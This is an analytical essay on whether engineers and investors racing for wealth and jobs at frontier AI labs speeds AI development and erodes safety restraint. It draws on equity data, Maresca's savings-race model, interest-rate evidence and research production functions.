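# How individual races for AI wealth and jobs accelerate frontier development

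## The claim and the terms it needs

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general AI models. Some people join or invest in these labs partly because they worry about their own future. They expect transformative AI, meaning AI able to replace most human labour or greatly raise economic growth, and want to own something valuable or hold a good position before it arrives.

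The claim is that these choices, each reasonable for the person who makes it, together speed up AI development and weaken the restraint of those who worry about safety, even if nobody intends either result. The labs get more staff and money than they would otherwise have had, and they use both to build stronger models sooner. The people inside the labs become less willing to slow down because they now have fortunes and rivals to think about.

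The argument is a chain of four links. First, people want wealth or a secure position before AI lowers the value of ordinary work. Second, this motive draws researchers into AI labs and savings into lab shares when both would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Third, capabilities progress faster, meaning that models reach a given level of ability earlier than they otherwise would. Fourth, restraint weakens, where restraint is the willingness to delay, limit or stop development or release because of risk. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives two examples of restraint: abandoning a research project that fails to meet a high bar of safety, and holding a system back until there is good evidence that it poses no risk to the public.

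Askell and her co-authors, all three then at OpenAI, wrote about companies. They argued that a firm that cuts its spending on safety can develop faster, which improves its expected place in the race and worsens its rivals', giving them a reason to cut too. The claim about wealth and jobs is about the individual engineers and investors without whom no firm could race.

### What a frontier lab spends money on

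Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists the largest frontier developers as OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI. Their main purchase is computing power, or "compute", and some of them rent most of it from cloud companies. They use part of it for research and development and part for inference, which means running finished models for customers. "Research compute" is a narrower term for the computing power a lab uses for experiments, excluding final training runs and inference.

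OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, according to figures from its audited documents published in Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. The largest share, $19.18 billion, went to research and development, up from $7.81 billion the year before. Cost of revenue, which includes running the models for customers, came to $7.5 billion, sales and marketing to $5.73 billion, and administration to $1.57 billion. More than half of the research and development money, $10.59 billion, went to Microsoft, and Zitron thinks this most likely paid for training models. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure, as Epoch AI notes. At Anthropic, compute and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes'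 *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

AI labs probably spend more of their investors' money on compute than on staff. For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI estimates $4.1 billion for research and development compute, $2.7 billion for inference, and $2.9 billion for staff and everything else combined. Epoch worked from press reports and calls the estimate somewhat speculative. The figures are firmer for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, because both had to publish detailed accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026. Staff accounted for about 15 percent of MiniMax's spending in the first nine months of 2025 and about 23 percent of Z.ai's in the first six. At all three companies, compute cost at least twice as much as staff.

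### Equity, vesting and share sales

Labs pay their staff partly in equity, meaning shares or rights to shares in the company. *OpenAI's First Half Results* (Palazzolo, Efrati and Weinberg) reports that stock payments to employees were among OpenAI's largest expenses in the first half of 2025.

An employee usually comes to own this equity gradually by staying at the company, a process called vesting. Suppose an offer includes 4,000 shares, worth $100 each, that vest evenly over four years. If she leaves after one year, she keeps 1,000 shares and gives up 3,000, worth $300,000. If the share price has tripled by then, the shares she gives up are worth $900,000. She loses the same amount whatever her reason for leaving, including concern about safety.

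Shares in a company that is not on a stock exchange are hard to turn into cash. An existing owner, such as an early investor or an employee, can do so through a secondary sale, in which they sell shares they already hold and the company gets nothing. In a primary sale, the company issues new shares and keeps the proceeds. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) describes Anthropic's preparations in early 2026 for a secondary sale by some staff, alongside a primary funding round that could bring the company more than $20 billion. The company's planned stock market listing also combines the two kinds of sale, according to the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

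Only the primary sale gives the lab money to spend on chips and salaries. When an investor buys a departing engineer's shares, the money goes to the engineer. These sales can still help the lab indirectly, because staff value equity more when they can sell it. A lab whose employees can sell their shares can therefore make recruits a stronger offer.

### The permanent underclass idea

One version of the private motive is the permanent underclass idea, the belief that people without wealth when AI replaces labour will never be able to rise again. Jasmine Sun described it in a New York Times essay of April 2026, which CuencaHighLife reposted: people have a limited time to build wealth, after which everyone stays in their current class. The reasoning in *the permanent underclass* is that earning money by work is now the main way to change class, and that this route closes once AI labour is cheaper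 than human labour. People in Silicon Valley often joke about the idea, but *The Permanent Grind Class* describes some who have also pushed themselves to work harder than ever, because even a small chance that it is true seems to leave them only a few years. *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, which rejects the hope of escape, lists joining a big lab for its shares among the supposed ways out. These sources are essays and conversations, so they show that the motive exists but are weak evidence of how common it is. The chain doesn't depend on this belief, because a wish for high pay would lead the same engineer to take the same job.

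A person who joins a lab for money does not have to want or expect AI systems to prevail over people. The harm can arise even if she is entirely on the side of humanity and hopes that someone else will handle the risks.

### How sensible choices can add up badly

An externality is a cost or benefit of a choice that falls on people who did not make it. For example, a driver who puts off repairing his brakes saves money but endangers pedestrians. Askell and colleagues use a similar case, a recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault, to explain why companies tend to spend too little on preventing harm to people who don't buy their products. If faster AI development is dangerous, most of the danger added when an AI lab hires one more person falls on people outside the lab.

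A positional gain depends on being ahead of others and vanishes if everyone advances equally. For example, a spectator who stands up at a concert sees better only until everyone else stands too. Wealth from working at an AI lab is only partly positional, since a rich engineer can buy medicine or a house whatever her neighbours own. But the fear of ending up in an underclass is about rank, and people can't all move up in rank at once.

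The counterfactual effect of a choice is the difference between what happens and what would have happened without it. If a traveller gives up a seat on a full flight and a standby passenger takes it, the plane carries just as many people. Similarly, any decision to turn down a job at an AI lab may make little difference, because someone else may take the job.

A collective action problem is a situation in which each person does best by making a choice that leaves the group worse off if everyone makes it. In a drought, each household is better off watering its own garden, but the reservoir runs dry if they all do. The smallest example is the two-person prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two researchers would both prefer AI development to go slowly, and each can join a lab or stay out. Both start at 3. Joining adds 3 to a researcher's own result, but each hire speeds up development, which subtracts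 2 from both researchers' results. The table below shows the outcomes for these invented numbers, with researcher A's result first in each cell.

| | B stays out | B joins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A stays out** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A joins** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B stays out, A gets 4 by joining and 3 by staying out. If B joins, A gets 2 by joining and 1 by staying out. So A joins either way, B reasons the same way, and both end with 2 when they could have had 3. This happens because the private benefit of joining is 3, which is more than the 2 it costs the joiner but less than the 4 it costs A and B together. The externality is the difference between those two costs.

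Askell and colleagues write the choice in terms of trust. Let *p* be the probability that A gives to B staying out. A should stay out if

3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) > 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*).

The left side comes to 1 + 2*p* and the right side to 2 + 2*p*, so the condition fails for every value of *p*, and A joins however much she trusts B. The result changes if joining alone is worth only 2.5 in total, perhaps because shares are worth less in a lab that few good people will work for. The right side becomes 2 + 0.5*p*, and A does better by staying out whenever she thinks the probability that B will stay out is above two thirds. Her choice now depends on how confident she is in B. Askell and colleagues still count such a case as a collective action problem if both sides expect the worst, because they define the problem by what is best for each side given what it expects of the other. A stricter definition,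 which they take from the philosopher Jon Elster, requires that not cooperating be the better choice whatever others do.

The table reduces a labour market of thousands to two players, and it assumes that a researcher who stays out slows AI development. If the lab would hire someone equally good the next day, she loses 3 by staying out and prevents no harm to anyone else. The table also counts only the players' payoffs. A price war is a collective action problem for the companies in it, as Askell and colleagues point out, but it mostly benefits their customers. Someone who thinks that faster AI progress will benefit the public can accept every number in the table and still be glad that both researchers joined.

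### What would make the claim false

An inflow of applicants or money might change nothing. If labs have a long queue of candidates who are nearly as good as the people they hire, one more applicant only changes who gets the job. New money might go to shareholders selling their stakes, or sit in the bank. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, estimates that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion on hand. Revenue from customers might also fund the expansion without investors. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.286 billion, EconoTimes reports, well above what it spent on compute. But unspent cash can still help a lab secure compute. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, and suppliers probably wouldn't have agreed to that with a customer that had no reserves.

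More people and more money might not speed up progress, because new researchers could repeat one another's work or wait in line for the same chips. Askell and colleagues note that patent races, the nearest well-studied relative of an AI race, encourage innovation but also lead to duplicated effort. More people and money accelerate development only if a given capability arrives earlier than it otherwise would, and a bigger payroll or a longer list of published papers would not be enough to show that.

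Or restraint might be unaffected. A company is tempted to cut corners for speed only if being first is worth a lot. Askell and colleagues concede that it may not be, and they expect less of a race to the bottom on safety when it isn't. Latecomers can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes in the market and wait for the rules to become clear. Drug companies also want to reach the market quickly but generally don't race to the bottom, which Askell and colleagues attribute mainly to regulation, liability and market forces that make unsafe products costly for the companies that sell them. Inside a lab, personal wealth could even have the opposite effect from the one claimed, since an engineer whose shares have already vested can afford to resign.

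These failures weaken the claim in different ways. If inflows don't speed up progress, the part about speed is wrong, but equity could still make a lab's existing staff more reluctant to call for a delay. If progress does speed up but labs stay as cautious as before, they reach dangerous capabilities sooner, and how bad that is depends on whether safety work speeds up too.

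## Why people race for wealth and jobs before advanced AI

High pay draws people into any industry. Transformative AI would add a reason to hurry, because a person's wealth when AI replaces labour may determine how much of the economy they control afterwards. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models this idea with households that compete by saving.

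### The savings race

Households in Maresca's model earn wages, spend part of their income and save the rest. They all know that transformative AI may arrive, and they agree on how likely it is to arrive in any given year. When it arrives, productivity growth jumps from 1.8 to 30 percent a year, and AI takes over all human labour. The income that workers used to earn goes to whoever controls the AI that does their jobs. The total amount of labour is fixed, so one household can control more of it only if others control less.

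A household's portion depends on how its wealth compares with everyone else's at that moment. Maresca leaves open whether the rich get more through markets or through politics, and simply assumes a formula:

AI labour of household *i* = (*k*ᵢ / *K*)^λ ÷ the average of (*k* / *K*)^λ over all households

Here *k*ᵢ is the household's capital and *K* is the average household's capital. A result of 1 means an average amount of AI labour.

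The parameter λ (lambda) sets how strongly a household's wealth affects the amount of AI labour it gets. At 0, wealth has no effect, as if the government gave each household one AI worker to replace its own lost labour. At 1, a household that is 10 percent richer than another gets 10 percent more AI labour. Above 1, AI labour rises faster than wealth, so the same household gets 21 percent more when λ is 2 and 46 percent more when λ is 4. Economists call a number like λ an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a one percent change in another.

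Suppose there are only two households, A and B. The table shows A's share of all AI labour, in percent.

| Wealth when AI arrives | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A 100, B 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| A 120, B 100 | 50 | 54.5 | 59.0 | 67.5 |
| A 120, B 120 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| A 300, B 100 | 50 | 75 | 90 | 98.8 |

With λ at 1, A can raise its share from 50 to 54.5 percent by saving 20 more. B has the same incentive, and once both have saved the extra 20, each is back at 50 percent. Both still own the money, but they have given up spending they would have preferred. Maresca calls this a form of prisoner's dilemma, since all households would be better off if they agreed to save only as much as expected growth justifies.

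In the model, interest rates rise, even though so much saving would normally push them down. A household can either hold its savings as capital or lend them out, and only capital counts towards its share of AI labour. Households therefore lend only if the interest makes up for the AI labour that the same money would have secured. This compensation grows with λ, with the probability that AI arrives next year, and with the future wages at stake.

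When λ is 1, meaning that wealth counts in proportion, the one-year interest rate starts at 9.85 percent if households accept the timeline of Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster, and at 16.34 percent if they accept the earlier dates on the forecasting site Metaculus. Without the competition (λ = 0), the rate is about 3 percent under either timeline. Raising λ from 1 to 4 adds only one or two percentage points.

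In Maresca's model, households in the race save about 80 percent of everything the economy produces. Without the race, they would at first run down their capital because they expect to be rich soon. Maresca concedes that 80 percent is extreme and that real households would respond less, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

Some of Maresca's assumptions make the race fiercer than it would be in reality. Maresca assumes that every household shares the beliefs of people who follow AI closely, but acknowledges that the average household probably expects life to go on much as before. Maresca also assumes that the total amount of labour is fixed. In practice, a company that wants more AI labour can buy more chips and run more copies of a model, so one owner's gain need not be another's loss. Maresca mentions this alternative but leaves it for later work.

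The model also treats all capital alike, so a stake in a bakery counts for as much as a stake in a frontier lab. It takes the arrival date of AI as given, so household saving cannot bring AI closer. Maresca acknowledges that the pace of AI development probably depends on private research spending, which could rise with people's expectations. The model therefore supports the first step in the argument, that people have a motive to race, but does not show whether the race speeds up AI development.

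### What interest rates show

The model's prediction about interest rates can be tested. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) had already argued in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that expecting transformative AI should raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. Someone who expects to be far richer in ten years has less reason to save, and someone who expects AI to kill everyone has none. With fewer people willing to lend, borrowers have to pay more. Maresca's case without competition is the same as the 2023 paper's growth scenario. In a race, people save more instead of less, but rates still rise. Low rates therefore count against both theories, but high rates alone wouldn't prove that a race was on.

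In the online post that grew into their paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly wrong.

Rates have risen since, but by far less than the model requires. The ten-year US government bond yielded 4.85 percent in late November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *10-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 4.85% as Buyers Chase Duration* (2026). Bond traders expected inflation of 2.15 percent a year over the same period, according to a Chinese financial news report, 金融界's *AI抛售风暴之下，市场交易逻辑从抗通胀转向防经济放缓* (2026), so the real rate was about 2.7 percent. The thirty-year bond yielded 5.43 percent before subtracting inflation in mid-October, according to Yardeni's *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* (2026). Maresca's real thirty-year rates are above 12 percent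 with the race and between 5.7 and 7.2 percent without it.

AI news doesn't seem to explain even the recent rise in the natural rate of interest, the real rate that would hold once temporary shocks had passed. Many estimates of this rate for the United States have gone up by about one percentage point since 2020. In "Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?", Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) added up its movements in the three-day windows around major AI releases and found a total fall of 0.23 to 0.35 points. They attributed about a fifth of the rise to news about government deficits.

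Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied 30 releases by four AI labs between November 2022 and December 2025 and also found that long-term yields fell around them. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls came mainly around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner. Under Maresca's 2025 model, news that AI is closer should have pushed yields up.

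But falling yields don't show that investors dismiss transformative AI. Andrews and Farboodi think investors take it seriously, since AI releases wouldn't otherwise move government bonds. Yields may fall because the gains from AI go to wealthy households that save a lot and want safe assets, or because AI improves the government's finances and so makes its bonds safer. Maresca has since built a model with unequal households in which the safe interest rate drops to near zero while growth climbs from 2 to 11 percent. In the abstract, which appears in *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, Maresca warns against using long-term yields to gauge what markets expect from AI.

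Bond yields in the autumn of 2026 were no easier to interpret. They fell sharply in October as investors sold AI stocks and bought government bonds, then rose again in November on fears about inflation (MarketWatch, *The bond market now has an even bigger fear*, 2026). In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, Brooks (2026) found that a sell-off in early November barely moved long yields, and attributed their rise to government deficits. A Reuters column suggests that bond markets may at last be adjusting to AI spending plans.

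A real interest rate of 2.7 percent is hard to reconcile with an economy-wide race to save. It is weak evidence about a race among AI engineers, who could all be rushing to get rich without affecting the bond market.

### What a lab job offers that savings do not

Most people can't build much wealth in such a race by saving. An engineer who saves $50,000 a year needs 20 years to reach $1 million, ignoring investment returns. If a frontier lab pays her partly in equity, she can build capital without cutting her spending, and the amount she receives doesn't depend on how much she already owns.

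Until recently, a job at an AI lab was also one of the few ways to get equity in it. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), which its author generated with AI, treats AI stocks as insurance against an AI that displaces investors' consumption. Investors in its model can't buy privately held AI capital, so they pay a premium for the AI stocks they can buy. Lab employees received private capital in return for their work. According to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026), Anthropic's staff held about 1.8 billion options, each a right to buy one share at a fixed price, which averaged $2.91. When Anthropic listed on the stock market at $83 a share on 19 November 2026, the average option was worth about $80.

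Now that anyone can buy Anthropic's shares, a new recruit has less of an edge over an outside investor, though the outsider can buy only as many as her savings allow. For an engineer who fears that AI will replace her kind of work, shares in her employer are good insurance because they are likely to be worth most if that happens. If AI disappoints, the shares may be worth little, but she can still earn a living from her skills. The shares can't protect her, however, if AI does well and her employer doesn't, in which case she could lose both her job and her savings.

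An engineer at a frontier lab may also gain things that savings can't buy, such as knowledge of how the strongest systems work and relationships with the people who run the labs. If connections matter more than money after the transition to advanced AI, these could be worth more than the salary. This is conjecture, but it would explain why someone who doubts that money will keep its value could still want the job.

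Competition for these jobs resembles the savings race. Fore reports in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that some candidates spend more than $4,000 on private coaching for Anthropic's interviews. Aline Lerner, who founded a company that prepares people for interviews, thinks the price makes sense if the coaching adds $200,000 to a salary. But if every candidate hires a coach, the number of jobs stays the same and only the coaches are better off.

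### What Anthropic's staff own

When Anthropic listed at $83 a share, its approximately 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion in stock, an average of about $44 million each (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth…*). The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day, which raised the total above $270 billion.

Few employees have close to the average. Cameron cites model-based estimates that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million and about 600, mostly early employees, hold more than $100 million. IANS's *Anthropic IPO creates over 5,000 of its employees millionaires* (2026) puts the number with more than $1 million at roughly 5,100. If these estimates are right, the median employee has only a little over $10 million, less than a quarter of the average, and about 200 employees have less than $1 million.

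When employees joined probably explains much of the spread. IANS reports that Anthropic had fewer than 1,000 employees at the end of 2024, so at least four in five current employees joined after that. The company was already famous and highly valued by then, so their equity had less room to grow.

Much of this wealth is still on paper. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their stock on the first day of trading, and they can sell another 35 percent after the company reports its 2026 earnings, as Fore explains. If the price holds, someone with $10 million in shares could cash out $1 million immediately and another $3.5 million after the earnings report. She would have to hold the remaining $5.5 million for longer, so she would still have a stake in the share price. These terms are more generous than usual, since many companies bar insiders from selling any stock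 for several months after listing.

### Money, mission and curiosity

People who made fortunes at frontier AI labs may not have joined for the money. An engineer may take a job at one because the problems are interesting, or because she thinks careful people should be the ones to build dangerous systems. Many have more than one reason and couldn't say which one decided the matter.

Anthropic reportedly asks job candidates how they would feel if it someday gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. Fore links the question to concerns attributed to Dario Amodei, the chief executive, that large financial rewards could make it harder to keep employees who are committed to the mission. One candidate wrote on Blind, an anonymous site for employees, that they had honestly answered that they would not be happy.

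The question is decent evidence that Anthropic thinks money attracts some of its applicants, but it is a poor way to find out which ones. Any candidate can easily say they would accept the loss, and one who has paid for coaching will probably have practised saying it. An honest "no" doesn't reveal much either, because someone who cares deeply about safety can still be unhappy to lose her savings.

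Pay is stronger evidence that money draws people to these jobs. Anthropic advertises base salaries of $350,000 to $850,000 for staff software engineers, a senior grade, on top of any equity. In its stock market filing, the company describes competition for employees on economic terms as "exceptionally intense". If enough people would take these jobs for the mission alone, it could offer much less. But high salaries don't show that the people who accept them fear ending up in an underclass, since trading firms also pay engineers very well.

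How staff spend the money tells us less about why they sought it. Kanchwala's *Here's What Anthropic Employees Plan To Do With Their Wealth* summarises a New York Times report that many want to buy and furnish family homes and support relatives, while some are looking into charitable gifts worth millions. Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. People can be generous with money they worked hard to get, and someone might buy a family home because she fears the future or simply because she is well paid.

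The next date for selling shares may be more revealing. If people stayed at Anthropic mainly for the money, some should leave once they have sold enough to live on. It would also matter where they went, because the company's turnover figures don't distinguish an engineer who quits to start a safety charity from one who quits to retire.

To judge whether individual races for wealth and jobs accelerate frontier development, it helps to know how many people would have gone elsewhere if labs paid ordinary wages. That number includes an engineer who sincerely believes in the mission but would have stayed at a university without the higher pay.

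### Whether wealth would protect anyone

The private race makes sense only if wealth still helps its owner after the transition, and there are good reasons to doubt that. If AI escapes human control, shares are worth nothing. If people keep control but a small group takes over, property lasts only as long as that group allows it, because ownership depends on courts and police, and whoever controls a powerful enough AI may not need to respect either. Conspicuous wealth could even be dangerous. When Sulla seized power in Rome in 82 BC, he published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill and whose property the state took, and some people were listed because they were rich. Later, the great landowning families of the western empire bound much of the rural population to the land, but military rulers replaced them as the ruling class after the empire fell.

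In Maresca's terms, the objection is that λ could be zero, so that wealth brings no AI labour, or even negative, so that wealth reduces the owner's share. Maresca mentions negative values but sets them aside, assuming that wealth is an advantage.

The best reply is that wealth can be worth having as insurance even if it fails in most scenarios. The extra incentive to save in Maresca's model is proportional to λ, so a household that is unsure of λ would act on its average value. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that property survives (λ = 2), a 50 percent chance that wealth makes no difference (λ = 0), and a 20 percent chance that the new rulers penalise the rich (λ = −1). The average is 0.6 + 0 − 0.2 = 0.4, so she still has a reason to build up wealth, though it is less than half as strong as if she were sure that λ was 1. Money would also be useful if transformative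 AI came late or never came, and in the meantime it can pay for medical care or a move to another country.

This reply justifies the choice only for the individual. The engineer can treat the chance of each future as fixed because her own work barely changes it. But if thousands of people reason the same way and their work brings powerful AI before anyone can control it, the futures in which their shares are worthless become more likely for all of them.

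## How additional researchers speed up AI progress

Frontier labs improve their models by using more computing power, which depends mainly on money, and by finding methods that reach the same capability with less computing power, which is called algorithmic progress. Researchers contribute mostly to algorithmic progress, which has been fast. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of how quickly the computing power needed for a given capability falls. The estimates range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, depending on the size of the model and the stages of training included.

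### The research production function

Economists connect researchers with progress through a production function, a formula that gives the output from any mix of inputs. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write it for an AI lab as

rate of improvement = θ × *A*^φ × *F*(*K*, *L*)^λ

Here *A* is the quality of the lab's algorithms, *K* is the lab's research compute and *L* is the labour of its researchers. The function *F* combines compute and labour into a single amount of research effort, and θ (theta) is a constant.

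The exponent φ (phi) describes how past discoveries affect new ones. If φ is below 1, returns diminish, so each further percent of improvement takes more effort than the last. This happens because researchers find the easy ideas first. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of easy gains that labs have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

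The exponent λ (lambda, unrelated to the λ in Maresca's savings model) accounts for the penalty for working in parallel, which arises because two teams may pursue the same idea without knowing it. If λ is 0.5, doubling research effort makes progress only 41 percent faster.

Suppose φ and λ are both 0.5. Once a lab's algorithms are four times as efficient, the same research effort improves them at half the old percentage rate, and the lab needs four times the effort to restore that rate. Cunningham and colleagues' rough figures for the industry fit this pattern, with algorithmic efficiency and research effort each growing about threefold a year. So a lot of the hiring at frontier labs may only keep progress from slowing. It still accelerates development in the sense that matters here, because the same models would arrive later without the new staff.

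The remaining piece is *F*, which Whitfill and Wu write as

*F* = [γ*K*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)*L*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where γ (gamma) is the weight on compute. The important number is σ (sigma), the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily a lab can replace compute with researchers or the reverse. If researchers become 1 percent more expensive relative to compute, a lab that keeps its costs down will raise its compute per researcher by σ percent. Above 1, the two inputs are substitutes. Below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either holds back the other.

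The table shows how much research effort a lab gets if it hires more staff but buys no more compute. Effort starts at 1, and compute and labour have equal weight.

| Staff multiplied by | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.47 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.61 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.98 | 10 | 35.4 |

Most of the debate about σ concerns the bottom row, because economists want to know what would happen if AI systems multiplied the research workforce many times. For a lab that doubles its staff, any value of σ from 0.5 upwards gives a similar result, and ordinary hiring is useless only if σ is close to zero.

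### Can staff make up for scarce compute?

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how four labs (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) divided their resources between 2014 and 2024. They report 27 firm-years of data, though the years they list for each lab add up to 25. Over that decade, compute became far cheaper relative to researchers. A lab that can easily swap one for the other should have responded with much more compute per researcher.

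In the baseline version, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, σ, is 2.58, meaning that when pay doubled relative to the price of compute, labs increased compute per researcher about sixfold. If this estimate is right, extra staff help even when a lab can't get more chips, because they can design experiments more carefully, choose better ones to run, and learn more from small ones.

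The other version counts experiments instead of raw compute. A trick that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so as frontier models grow, a useful test of a new idea takes more compute. Whitfill and Wu therefore divide a lab's research compute by its training compute to get the number of near-frontier experiments it can run. Counted this way, experiments became more expensive relative to researchers, yet labs spent a growing share of their budgets on them, which suggests that researchers could not substitute for experiments. The estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, new researchers add nothing unless the lab can also run more experiments, because their ideas have to wait to be tested.

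The data are too weak to settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every lab in every year. The number of frontier experiments in their data therefore never changes, and they acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. Using the wrong ratio would distort the estimate only if the true ratio changed over the decade. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later Epoch AI estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10 percent.

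The baseline estimate is also shaky. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, but it crosses 1, the line between substitutes and complements. And if raw compute were the right input, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate.

Whitfill and Wu also wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* with seven co-authors. The paper calls their earlier findings inconclusive and offers no new estimate of σ. It suggests that labs give teams random amounts of staff and compute and compare the results. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Labs could also publish how many of their employees do research and how they split their research budgets among staff, experiments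 and running AI agents.

A lab's budget can be used to estimate how much a small change in staff would affect research effort. If an extra dollar spent on researchers brought more progress than an extra dollar spent on chips, a sensible lab would shift money from chips to researchers. Cunningham and colleagues show that once a lab has made all such shifts, the staff share of its research budget equals the elasticity of research effort to staff. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training frontier models. This is evidence of what labs believe researchers are worth, and those beliefs could be wrong.

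### An illustrative example: minutes and days

Suppose a lab spends 30 percent of its research budget on staff, and λ is 0.5. The elasticity of its progress with respect to staff is then 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, so increasing the number of researchers by 1 percent speeds up progress by 0.15 percent. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured this elasticity well.

If the lab has 3,000 researchers and hires one more, its staff grows by 0.033 percent and its progress speeds up by 0.005 percent. The lab then achieves in one year what would otherwise have taken a year and about 26 minutes.

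With 1,000 more researchers, progress is (4,000 ÷ 3,000)^0.15 = 1.044 times as fast, which gains the lab about 16 days a year. This is less than the 18 days that a thousand separate gains of 26 minutes would add up to, because of diminishing returns. The table shows how the results change with the elasticity.

| Elasticity of progress to staff | One extra researcher | 1,000 extra researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
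| 0 | nothing | nothing |
| 0.05 | 9 minutes | 5 days |
| 0.15 | 26 minutes | 16 days |
| 0.30 | 53 minutes | 33 days |

If half of the original 3,000 researchers had stayed away because labs paid ordinary wages, the lab would initially make about 36 days' less progress a year, assuming an elasticity of 0.15. The gap would grow more slowly over time, because the fully staffed lab would also run out of easy ideas sooner.

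### Where the recruits come from

Cunningham and colleagues cite Epoch AI estimates that total staff at frontier labs grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. Anthropic's staff grew more than fivefold in the two years to November 2026, which is in the same range. These counts include salespeople and lawyers, so they are only a rough guide to the number of researchers.

Growth in the labs' combined staff can't come from researchers moving between them, though those moves get a lot of attention. If the combined staff doubles in a year, at least half of the people there at the end were not at any of the labs at the start.

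A recruit from outside AI speeds up development the most. Hiring a physicist or a trading firm's programmer adds one person to AI research without taking anyone away from it, though the recruit may need months to learn the field. She may also bring useful techniques, such as ways to make code run faster on specialised chips.

When a new researcher joins an AI lab, the loss to the rest of the economy depends on her old job. *The Allocation of Talent* (Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny, 1991) argues that the ablest people go wherever pay rises most steeply with ability. Economies grow faster when these people start businesses and improve technology, and more slowly when they compete over existing wealth. In the paper's international data, countries with more engineering students grew faster and countries with more law students grew more slowly. By this reasoning, the economy loses little when a lab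 hires a trader whose profits were mostly other traders' losses, and more when it hires a turbine designer, though both speed up AI to the same extent.

A move between labs leaves the total number of researchers unchanged. In the example above, if 100 researchers leave one lab of 3,000 for another of the same size, the second lab gains about 1.80 days of progress a year and the first loses about 1.85. The move can still increase overall progress if the new employer has more compute per researcher, so that people spend less time waiting to test their ideas.

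When researchers move between labs, the larger effect is probably on know-how. A researcher who changes labs knows which experiments failed at her old one and is unlikely to repeat them, even if she keeps the old lab's secrets. This saves her new colleagues duplicated work and helps a lab that is behind catch up. New companies benefit in the same way when their founders come from an existing lab. The most advanced models arrive sooner only if the leading lab also learns something, or if the two labs' ideas work better together.

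Academics who already work on AI speed it up less by joining a lab than the physicist does, because labs could already read their papers. A professor who joins a lab gets far more compute, so she probably makes faster progress. But much of her work then becomes secret, and she stops training students who might have become researchers themselves. Over a long enough period, her move could even slow AI progress.

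Someone who leaves an independent safety organisation to build more capable models at an AI lab speeds up development and reduces the work that might make it safe. If she joins the lab's safety team instead, she can mostly continue her safety work, and may do it better with access to unreleased models. But safety research can also speed up AI. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it. Researchers generally regard it as a safety technique, but it also made models more useful and arguably sped up the whole field.

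### Would someone else have taken the job?

The 26-minute gain in the example depends on the lab having one more researcher because she joined. If the lab would have filled the post anyway, her effect is only the difference between her output and the runner-up's. If the runner-up would have been 90 percent as productive as her, the gain shrinks to less than three minutes.

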